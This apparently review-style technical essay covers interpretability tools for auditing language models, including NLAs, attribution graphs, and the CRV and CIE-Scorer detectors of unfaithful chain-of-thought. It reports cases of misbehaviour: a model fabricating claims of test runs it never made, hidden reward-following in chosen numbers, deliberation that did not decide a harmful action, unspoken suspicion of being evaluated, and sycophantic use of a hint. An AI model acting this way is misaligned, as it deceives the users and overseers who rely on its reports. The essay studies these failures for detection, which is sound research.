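By September, the main tool was the NLA. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a Claude-based investigator that reads transcripts with an NLA and looks for differences between what the model represented and what it wrote. Claude then groups the findings, and people review them. The section on these internal analyses contains no attribution graphs.

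In one coding session, the model had no tool for running code. It rewrote a game's computer opponent in two versions and told the user that the second had won decisively in its runs. The NLA's description of those tokens included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session". We already know the claim was false because the model couldn't run code. The NLA adds evidence that the model represented the claim as false while making it, which would make it a fabrication rather than an honest mistake.

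In another group of transcripts, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the NLA's output suggested that it had already decided to take it. If that is right, the written deliberation didn't determine the action. An NLA can't establish this alone, but one could test it by replacing the deliberation with an argument for the opposite choice and checking whether the action changes.

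The main weakness of NLAs is that their output includes made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and training did not reduce that rate. Claims about general themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, and had no similar way to check claims about what the model believed or intended.

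Researchers tested one claim about an unreported motive by comparing the model's answers with and without the suspected cause. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the line, it always gave an odd number.

At the end of the line of code, the NLA's descriptions mentioned that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the second half of the NLA to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's residual stream at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while a change in a random direction had less effect. This is fairly strong evidence that the model's belief about the reward influenced its answer, though the setting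 was artificial and the model was sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

NLAs can also detect when a model suspects it is being tested, which matters because the model may behave better then. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the suspicion in its text. On an evaluation about blackmail, however, the NLA detected it less often than reading the text did, because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. An auditor should therefore use an NLA in addition to reading the transcript.

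The tools answer different questions about a suspected motive:

| Tool | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | Which known concepts are present at a token | Whether they affected the answer |
| NLA | What the activation may represent, described in sentences | Whether the details are true and whether they affected the answer |
| Activation steering | Whether strengthening or weakening a concept changes behaviour | Which path the effect took |
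| Attribution graph | Which paths may have contributed to one token, and roughly how much | Whether the original model uses those paths, until someone intervenes |

The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a section on looking inside the model, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so internal analysis remains part of these audits. The absence of graphs from the April and September sections doesn't show that Anthropic has stopped using them. A likely reason for the change is that an automated investigator can read NLA descriptions across many long transcripts, while a graph covers one token and takes time to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and more laborious methods, such as attribution graphs, to test them.

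## Scoring many chains of thought automatically

Reading attribution graphs by hand is too slow for checking many chains of thought, since one set of arithmetic chains contains 155,434 steps. Researchers have therefore trained programs to score the graphs. Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) predicts whether a step is wrong, and CIE-Scorer predicts whether a whole chain is unfaithful.

### Finding wrong steps

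CRV relies on the idea that the graph of a wrong step differs from the graph of a right one in ways a program can detect without knowing what any feature means. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

1. They replaced the model's MLPs with per-layer transcoders. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps the 128 most active ones at each token.
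2. They built an attribution graph at the last token of each reasoning step.
3. They pruned the graph and reduced it to a list of numbers, such as the count of active features, their average and highest activations, their spread across layers, the influence of error nodes, and the shortest path from the prompt to the output.
4. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was right.

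The model evaluated arithmetic and Boolean expressions and solved problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school maths questions. A larger Llama model judged whether each step was correct. For the expressions, a program also checked whether the expression remaining after each step had the right value. For these, the researchers kept only the steps on which both checks agreed. They dropped everything after the first error, because a later step can calculate correctly from a wrong number.

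The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a method ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | Best baseline | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.45 | 92.47 |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 58.81 | 75.87 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.55 | 70.17 |

The best baselines used only the model's output scores. Probes on the model's hidden states did little better than chance. On two of the three tasks, the simpler probe did best on the token embeddings, before the model has computed anything, so these probes may have been too weak for a fair comparison.

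When errors are rare, a method with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. To catch 95 percent of the wrong arithmetic steps, CRV also has to flag 37 percent of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would flag about 3,800 steps, of which 114 would be wrong.

The shape of the graph matters less than you would expect from the idea behind CRV. On arithmetic, leaving out the measures of how the nodes connect lowered the AUROC by only 1.6 points, compared with 4.2 points for leaving out the statistics on activation and influence.

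CRV also transfers poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the best baseline, and one trained on Boolean problems scored 44.37, worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks together scored 90.51 on arithmetic and 70.62 on GSM8K, so one classifier can cover several tasks if it is trained on labelled errors from each. Anyone checking a new kind of reasoning would probably have to collect such errors first.

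Zhao and colleagues also corrected two errors by intervening on features. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied 7 by 14, although it should have added the other 7 first. CRV flagged that step, and the graph contained a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In the other, the model subtracted 41 from −1 when it should have multiplied 41 by −1. It multiplied correctly after they strengthened a multiplication feature.

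These are two selected cases, with no success rate and no comparison with other features. In the first, addition was the only other operation in the expression, so it was the only one left when multiplication was suppressed. The result is good evidence that the feature promotes multiplication, but weaker evidence that CRV can find the cause of an error.

### Wrong steps and unfaithful steps

The multiplication example also shows that a wrong step can be faithful. The model wrote that it was multiplying 7 by 14, and a multiplication feature helped produce that step, so the text seems to match the computation. CRV correctly flagged the step as an error, but it would be a mistake to treat that flag as a sign of unfaithfulness. Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 is unfaithful, but every step in it is correct, so even a perfect detector of wrong steps would not flag it.

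Some work mixes correctness with faithfulness. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) trains a classifier on attribution graphs from a system that looks up documents before answering. The classifier learns to separate "correct" answers from "unfaithful" ones, so it could succeed by recognising errors.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, recorded both properties for 1,183 chains of thought:

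| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Labeling every chain with a wrong answer as unfaithful would catch 204 of the 389 unfaithful chains and mislabel 189 faithful ones. This is a poor detector but much better than guessing, so a program trained on these labels could improve its score a good deal by learning to spot wrong answers.

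*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined 633 of these chains, from two open models, and found that a wrong answer was the dominant predictor of the human label. It also tested a measure of how much the final answer depends on each written step. More dependence should mean a more faithful chain, but chains with more dependence were more likely to be labeled "unfaithful", and the measure's AUROC was only 34.9. Either the measure or the labels must be missing much of what people mean by faithfulness.

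### What the faithfulness labels record

FaithCoT-Bench contains 100 questions each on logic, common misconceptions and algebra, plus 78 on biomedicine. Four models answered the questions, then two annotators read each question, chain of thought and answer and looked for eight signs of unfaithfulness. The most common sign was skipping a necessary step. Another was explaining the chosen option at length while neglecting the alternatives.

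Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct ground truth, because the annotators couldn't observe the model's internal reasoning. The annotators discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Their high final agreement shows that they applied the rules consistently, but they could still have been wrong about the computation behind a text when they agreed about the text itself.

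In one example, a model explains that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and concludes, correctly, that the word did not originally stand for anything. The annotators marked the chain as unfaithful because they thought it reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation. I find it hard to see a reversal in the text, and reading the text can't show how the model chose its answer.

The rules can also give the wrong label even when annotators apply them correctly. If a model recalls an answer from memory and writes it down with almost no working, the chain skips steps but may match the computation well. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 skips no steps, so an annotator would probably mark it as faithful, even though it doesn't match how Haiku computed the sum.

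### How CIE-Scorer works

Several of the benchmark's authors then built a detector that uses evidence from inside the model. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tested it on the benchmark's Llama 3.1 8B chains. CIE-Scorer treats each sentence as a unit:

1. It drops the tokens that the model was nearly certain to write. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative, has the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change. It keeps the tokens with the largest effects, giving extra weight to those the model was unsure about.
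2. It traces a small circuit for the sentence, working back from the last of the chosen tokens. Only features at the chosen tokens can be sources.
3. A small neural network turns each circuit into a vector. These vectors form the "internal" side.
4. For the "external" side, it averages the model's hidden states over the sentence at layer 15, and another small network adapts the result to the same size.
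5. It builds one graph for each side, with sentences as nodes. Each sentence has a link to the next one and weaker links to any later sentences with similar vectors.
6. It calculates the distance between the two graphs and calls the chain unfaithful if the distance is above a threshold.

The distance compares both the sentences and the links between them:

$$s = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \left[ \alpha\,(A_{ij} - B_{kl})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert x_i - z_k \rVert^2 \right] \pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

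$A_{ij}$ and $B_{kl}$ are the strengths of links in the external and internal graphs, and $x_i$ and $z_k$ are the sentence vectors. The matching $\pi_{ik}$ measures how much of sentence $i$ in one graph corresponds to sentence $k$ in the other, and the method uses the matching that minimizes the total. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the links count relative to the vectors. If the two graphs are identical, the distance is 0.

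Before training, this distance means little, because the two sides start out as unrelated lists of numbers. Training uses the human labels to make it meaningful. With $u = 1$ for a chain labelled unfaithful and $u = 0$ for one labelled faithful, the loss for each chain is

$$L = (1-u)\,s + u\,\max(0,\, m - s)$$

Suppose the margin $m$ is 1 and the distance between a chain's graphs is 0.3. If the chain is labeled "faithful", the loss is 0.3, and training reduces the distance. If it is labeled "unfaithful", the loss is $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$, and training increases the distance.

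The networks learn whatever makes the distance large for chains that annotators disliked. If wrong answers leave a recognisable pattern in the circuits or hidden states, the networks can use it. A large distance is therefore not independent evidence that the text and the computation disagree.

CIE-Scorer also builds its "external" side from the model's hidden states, which can carry information that the model never writes down. The method therefore compares two views of the inside of the model. A cleaner version would represent the sentences with a separate text encoder, which the method already uses to choose tokens.

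The small circuits also leave out some of the most useful evidence. When Haiku worked backwards from the user's suggested answer of 4, the path that revealed this began in the prompt. A circuit whose source features come only from chosen tokens in the sentence has no node for a feature at the user's 4, although features within the sentence might carry some of the same information. The links between sentences are based on their order and similarity, so they don't show whether one step influenced another.

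### Results and costs

Shen and colleagues score each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged chains that are labeled "unfaithful" with the share of chains labeled "unfaithful" that the method flags. On all four datasets, CIE-Scorer had the highest F1 of the methods they compared, by 1.4 to 4.2 points.

Their comparison leaves out the strongest method from the original benchmark, a language model that reads the whole chain and judges its faithfulness. The language-model judge they do include has the same scores as a weaker one from the benchmark, which grades individual steps. The table adds the missing judge's scores for the Llama chains:

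| Dataset | CRV | Judge of single steps | Judge of whole chains | CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | out of memory | 59.4 | 77.7 | 60.8 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 66.7 | 67.3 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 62.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | out of memory | 69.2 | 79.2 | 79.7 |

The whole-chain judge scores much higher on logic and slightly lower on the other three, and its average is higher (73.6 against 71.2). The comparison isn't exact, because CIE-Scorer needs some of the chains for training and the judge doesn't. The judge also has an advantage because it reads the text for signs of unfaithfulness, much as the annotators did.

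The small gaps between methods may not mean much. There are at most 100 Llama chains per dataset, and even if all were in the test set, chance could move an accuracy of 78 percent by about eight points in either direction. The AQuA and HLE-Bio results are also roughly swapped in the paper's ablation table.

The ablations suggest that each part of CIE-Scorer helps. Average F1 fell from about 71 to 58 when Shen and colleagues chose tokens by the model's uncertainty alone, to 62 when they used only the effects of replacing tokens, and to 61 when they removed the network that encodes the circuits. In these tests, they didn't train a similar detector on hidden states or text alone, which would be the best way to find out whether the circuits add anything.

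More encouragingly, different kinds of unfaithfulness produced different mismatches, even though the training used only the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful". Reasoning that seemed made up to justify an answer was associated with mismatches in the sentence vectors, while gaps or contradictions were associated with mismatches in the links. This pattern may reflect differences in the computation, but gaps and contradictions could also change a graph built from the text alone.

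CIE-Scorer traced 62 to 69 percent fewer tokens than CRV and used about half the memory. It took 68 percent less time on TruthfulQA and 47 percent less on AQuA. CRV ran out of memory on the other two datasets using a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes.

These savings are relative to CRV, which Zhao and colleagues say takes orders of magnitude more compute than methods that use only outputs or hidden states. They trained its transcoders on 32 Nvidia H200 chips, and they present it as a scientific instrument rather than a practical checker. Both methods also need access to the model's weights, while a judge needs only the text. A circuit-based score would justify the extra compute if it caught unfaithful chains that seem faithful when read, but FaithCoT-Bench can't show that because its labels come from reading the chains.

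### What better ground truth would look like

Researchers could get better labels from cases where they know what determined the answer, regardless of what is written in the chain of thought. They could plant a cause, as in hint experiments, and then confirm by intervention that it changed the answer. The test set should also contain equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful chains among the right answers, and among the wrong ones, so that a detector can't use the correctness of an answer to identify unfaithful chains.

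The hardest test would use pairs of chains with the same words but different computations. For example, researchers could collect cases where a model writes that the cosine of 23,423 is 0.8 and multiplies it by 5 to get 4. Half of the prompts would give the cosine, and the other half would give only the user's suggested answer of 4. Changing the features for the suggested 4 should change the written 0.8 only if the model was working backwards. A detector that reads only the chain would have to give both versions the same score.

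Later work in 2026 has improved the tests more than the labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compare the features that are active when a model answers directly with those that are active when it answers after a chain of thought. They use a single sparse autoencoder for both runs, remove the shared features from the direct run, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls:

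$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $r$ is the residual stream where the model gives it, and $r'$ is the same stream without the shared features. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features that the two runs didn't share had almost no effect. Overlap predicted $\Delta p$ poorly, since chains with above-average overlap were only about 8 percent more likely than usual to have an above-average $\Delta p$. This supports testing features by intervention instead of just comparing which ones are active. Intervention is also fairly quick, at about 15 seconds per measurement on one graphics card.

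But $\Delta p$ doesn't measure whether the text describes the computation. If Haiku used its size and last-digit features both with and without a written explanation about carrying, it could score highly even though the explanation was wrong. Wang and colleagues found important shared features that the chain never mentioned. Scores also vary greatly between tasks. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.92 on easy science questions and 0.17 on GSM8K. Difficulty may explain part of that gap, because removing features can't lower the answer's probability by more than its starting value.

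Young cites earlier evidence that different measures of faithfulness disagree on the same data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, compares existing measures and reaches a similar view. It concludes that the available "ground truth" still depends on particular tasks and ways of constructing examples, and that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve its scores on others. It recommends reporting several measures together, because each captures a different aspect of faithfulness.

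## What an attribution graph leaves out

Neither a person nor a program reading an attribution graph can find a step that the graph omits. Some omissions come from the design of the method and would occur even with a perfect transcoder. Others depend on how well the transcoder fits the prompt.

### Why the model attended to a word

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. The graph shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word instead of another.

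Earlier research on small models suggests an answer. Each attention layer has several heads, each with its own attention pattern. Some heads are induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. At the second "Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" because "Sally" came after the first "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods could show this, so for this prompt the attribution graph is arguably a step backwards.

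The method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph has no edges into attention weights. It therefore doesn't show that the word "Aunt" helped to make the attention weight on "Sally" large.

The gap matters more when an answer depends mainly on attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answered "B", which the graph traced to the letter B in the prompt and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". If Haiku had said it chose B because the war ended in 1945, this graph could neither support nor contradict that explanation.

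For the same reason, the graph of the cosine problem can't show why Haiku used the suggested answer of 4. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for using hints directed its attention to the 4. An auditor would want to know which kind of feature was responsible, because a model that flatters users may need different training from one that uses any number it finds in the prompt.

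Interventions with fixed attention can be misleading too. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a user disguised a dangerous request as a word puzzle. Haiku began to comply, then started a new sentence with "However" and refused. In the graph, features for the start of a sentence appeared to promote "However". When the researchers set those features to zero and kept attention fixed, the model mostly refused directly, without the "However", but when they let attention change, it went on complying. The features therefore mattered for the refusal, but largely through their effect on attention, which the graph leaves out.

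A user should suspect this problem when the main path in a graph just copies a word or letter from the prompt, or when replacing a word with little influence in the graph changes the answer. Running an intervention both with and without fixed attention tests for it more directly.

### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to cover part of this gap. Their method starts from the score that each head computes for a pair of positions. The query position is the one that receives information, and the key position is the one that may supply it:

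$$\text{score}(q, k) = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's fixed matrix. The softmax function then turns the head's scores for all the key positions into attention weights that add up to 1.

If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score}(q, k) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, a_j\, \left(v_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

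Feature $i$ is active at the query position with activation $a_i$, and feature $j$ is active at the key position with activation $a_j$. They add the vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ to the residual stream. In an example with invented numbers, an "aunt" feature has activation 2 at the query position and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature has activation 3 at the key position. If the head's matrix links their vectors with a strength of 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. Researchers can then rank the pairs by the size of their contributions.

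Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried the information along a given edge. This is hard to calculate in a transcoder graph because an edge can cross many layers and pass through a different head in each. If five layers with ten heads each lie between two features, the information can pass through one of the ten heads or none of them at each layer, which gives 11⁵ = 161,051 possible routes.

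Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Information on an edge can then pass through at most one head in sequence, although several heads may carry it in parallel. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{T}\, O_h V_h\, v_s\right) A_h$$

where $O_h V_h$ is the fixed matrix that determines how the head transforms the information it moves, and $A_h$ is its attention weight between the two positions.

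These graphs no longer replace the MLPs with transcoders, so effects through MLPs are not linear, and an edge may hold only for the prompt under study. Kamath and colleagues also tried two methods that instead replace or decompose the attention layers, but so much error built up across layers that error nodes dominated the graphs.

### What the new method recovers

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the method found two stages. First, heads at the first "Sally" searched for a title before the name, found "Aunt", and stored at "Sally" the information that the previous word was "Aunt". Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads searched for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular, and both searches led to "Sally".

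The researchers tested the second stage by weakening the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the chosen heads used them to compute attention scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change between 3 and 10 percent of the heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that the others normally compensate for the disrupted ones.

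For the question about 1945, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the right option, and responded more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened these features on option B and added them to A or C, and the results supported this mechanism.

That still doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features received input from features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for the question's mention of the end of the war. Error nodes hid most of the earlier computation. The new method therefore traces back one step further but doesn't show how the model recalled the date.

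Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered "No". Their most useful result for checking explanations is that they found no clear evidence that Haiku recalled the banana's color and compared it with the one in the question.

"Concordance" attention heads attended to "banana" when the stated color fitted, and "discordance" heads attended to it when the color didn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

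The same heads seem to check sums. When Haiku confirmed that 18 + 5 = 23, the researchers again saw no clear sign that it had first calculated 23. Instead, it seemed to use features for numbers that are 5 apart to check that the second number was 5. If the model said it had added 18 and 5 and compared the result with 23, that explanation would probably be unfaithful, even though the arithmetic is right.

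This would have been hard to see in a graph with fixed attention. In the banana example, both answers received strong input from similar features on the word "banana". The clearest difference was in which heads carried the information.

The new method has gaps too. Softmax makes positions compete for attention, so a head may have attended to one word because another scored poorly. The other words' scores are available, but a person has to search through them. The analysis of the Aunt Sally prompt also leaves out word order, which would matter if the prompt mentioned several aunts. None of the published case studies re-examines the cosine problem, so Haiku's use of the hint is still unexplained.

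### Later work on attention

Other researchers have tried replacing attention with more readable parts, much as a transcoder replaces an MLP. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes one such replacement, called Lorsa. In a two-layer model, Lorsa and transcoders together gave a complete graph of the kind of copying in the Aunt Sally example, but the model was too small to show much else of interest.

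When Lindsey and colleagues wrote their joint review with other research groups, nobody had reproduced the attention method on open models. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can now generate graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B with both transcoders and Lorsa. For each Lorsa node, the site lists the pairs of features that contributed most to its attention. However, Qwen3-1.7B is a small model, and the graphs still contain error nodes.

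Another approach is to change the model to use less attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that further training removed most of GPT-2's attention connections. In one example, five heads accounted for 80 percent of the effect under study, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. On average, explaining 90 percent of an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. The graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model and can't show how the ordinary GPT-2 reached an answer, so this approach would suit a developer better than an outside auditor.

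Anthropic's *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying what an attention head does across many texts. The tool could help researchers avoid naming a head after its role in a single prompt, a risk that Kamath and colleagues acknowledge.

### When error nodes block the trace

A method that explained attention perfectly would still need features to trace. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in which most of the words had scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal.

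This probably happened because the prompt was very unlike the transcoder's training text. That is a problem for safety work, because auditors often use strange prompts on purpose. The joint review reports that error nodes also kept researchers from tracing important circuits in many other cases.

This problem is easier to recognise than the one with attention because error nodes appear in the graph. A low replacement score is a warning, but the score covers the whole graph, so it helps to check where the errors are too. If they feed the feature the auditor cares about, the auditor can't trace the explanation past them, even if the rest of the graph is easy to read.

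Rewriting the scrambled request in ordinary spelling would probably give a clearer graph. But the model would no longer have to decode the words, so the new graph might omit the step the auditor wanted to see. Training the transcoder on scrambled text might help more, but only if the auditor knows in advance what kind of text to include.

Better transcoders reduce the errors only gradually. Ameisen and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding features, and the newer design from Zhuo and colleagues brought a small improvement.

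Using the model's own neurons would remove the errors, but the graph would be far larger. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that a graph with every MLP neuron has a replacement score of 1, since it doesn't approximate anything. When the researchers kept only 10 to 100 active units, the published Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, although another type of transcoder did not.

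The same paper used neurons to study expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B. A language model filtered the candidate neurons and kept those that seemed related to apology or distress. This made the set readable, but such a filter could also remove an unexpected cause. Researchers can still study the unread neurons later, whereas they can't break down an error node without a better transcoder.

### Features that were not active

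An attribution graph contains only active features, but a model sometimes gives an answer because some features suppress another and keep it inactive.

For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. The model replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Using the graph, they traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to almost any chat activate this group, so not answering seems to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further.

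When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate others for known names and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". The table uses invented numbers to show how this works for one "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 0:

| Source of input | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format | +3 | +3 |
| Unfamiliar name | +2 | 0 |
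| Known name or answer | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 5 | −1 |
| Is the feature active? | Yes | No |

An ordinary graph for the Jordan question would leave out this feature and the edge of −4 leading to it, because the feature's total is below the threshold. The graph could show why the model preferred basketball to other sports, but not why it was willing to answer.

The researchers solved this by comparing the two prompts. They looked for features active on at least one of them, then included the "can't answer" features in the analysis of the Jordan prompt. The method can still calculate the inputs to an inactive feature, so they could see which features had suppressed it.

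Strengthening the original model's "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made it name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening those features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

Activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer a question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

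The part they found may help explain a common kind of error. When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known name" and "known answer" features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It seems to have recognised Karpathy's name and treated that as a sign that it could name one of his papers.

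Comparing prompts works well when it is obvious which prompts to compare. A researcher who didn't suspect that familiarity mattered might never think to test an invented name like Michael Batkin. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a broader search, in which software removes active features one at a time and records which inactive features then switch on. This could still miss a feature that two others suppress independently, because when either one is removed, the other would still suppress it.

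Weights that apply to every prompt don't fully solve the problem either. To make those weights readable, researchers would like to keep only pairs of features that are active together. But if one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the filter would remove the important link between them.

A user is likely to run into this blind spot when asking why a model did *not* do something. For example, an auditor may ask why a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint. A graph of the words the model wrote may omit a feature that would have led it to mention the hint, or whatever suppressed that feature. A sensible first step would be to compare this run with one in which the model does mention the hint.

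### Why a clean graph is weak evidence

Published examples make these problems look rarer than they are. Lindsey and colleagues drew their case studies from the roughly one quarter of prompts that gave them satisfying insight. They call these case studies a biased sample and say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The figure of one quarter is a rough estimate of how often the researchers found a graph satisfying, for one model and the prompts they happened to choose. It doesn't measure the chance of detecting a hidden motive. Many of the other graphs may be accurate in what they show but too incomplete or complicated to answer the question.

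A study of rhyming poems shows how hard it is to interpret a feature's absence. In one couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before the model Haiku began the line that ended with that word, and interventions confirmed that these features influenced the line. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned using concepts for which the transcoder had no features.

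An auditor who finds no sign of a hidden motive faces the same uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance that a hidden motive affected an answer. Suppose also that a graph would reveal such a motive 25 percent of the time and would never show one that wasn't there. If the graph is clean, the chance of a hidden motive falls only to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.75}{0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8} \approx 0.16$$

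or 16 percent. With a method that detected 90 percent of such motives, it would fall to about 2 percent.

Ten clean graphs could all miss the motive for the same reason, if it always acts by directing attention or through a concept that the transcoder never learned. In the worst case, the chance that the model has the motive would still be 20 percent. If each graph had an independent chance of finding the motive, ten clean graphs would lower that figure to about 1 percent.

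When an attribution graph shows no hidden goal, that result is harder to check than a positive finding, because researchers have no goal-related features to intervene on. Lindsey and colleagues therefore say that failing to find problems would justify only a "very modest update" towards believing that a model is safe.

An auditor could make a negative result more informative by measuring how often the method finds motives known to exist. One team could train hidden motives into several copies of a model, and another team could look for them without knowing which copies have them. The motives should include some that work through attention and some that work by suppressing a response. The auditors should also report every prompt they tried, including those whose graphs they couldn't interpret. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the auditors read a hundred clear graphs and found nothing,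 or gave up on most of the graphs.

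## How a replacement model can match the output but not the mechanism

Error nodes show researchers where a graph is incomplete. But a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output almost perfectly by a different method, which leaves no noticeable gap in the graph. In the *Sparse Transformer* experiment, the MLP's output was a sum of known vectors. The transcoder reconstructed that output with an error of only 0.01, but its vectors had an average cosine similarity of just 0.709 with the true ones, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

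Training rewards a transcoder for producing accurate outputs from few active features, not for taking the same steps as the original. The transcoder can therefore learn a shorter route if that route needs fewer features.

### Two steps that become one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network whose mechanism they knew because they had set the weights by hand. It has two MLP layers and no attention. Its four inputs, $a$ to $d$, are each +1 (true) or −1 (false), and it checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer compares the members of each pair:

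$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1. If $c$ and $d$ differ too, either $g$ or $h$ is also 1, so $i$ is 1. If only one pair differs, $i$ is 0.

A CLT with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs with enough pressure towards sparsity, reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the outputs of both layers. The other four detected pairs that didn't differ.

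A graph from this CLT would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, but the original network could not write the answer without its second-layer neuron. PLTs trained on the same network captured this dependence, with second-layer features that read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

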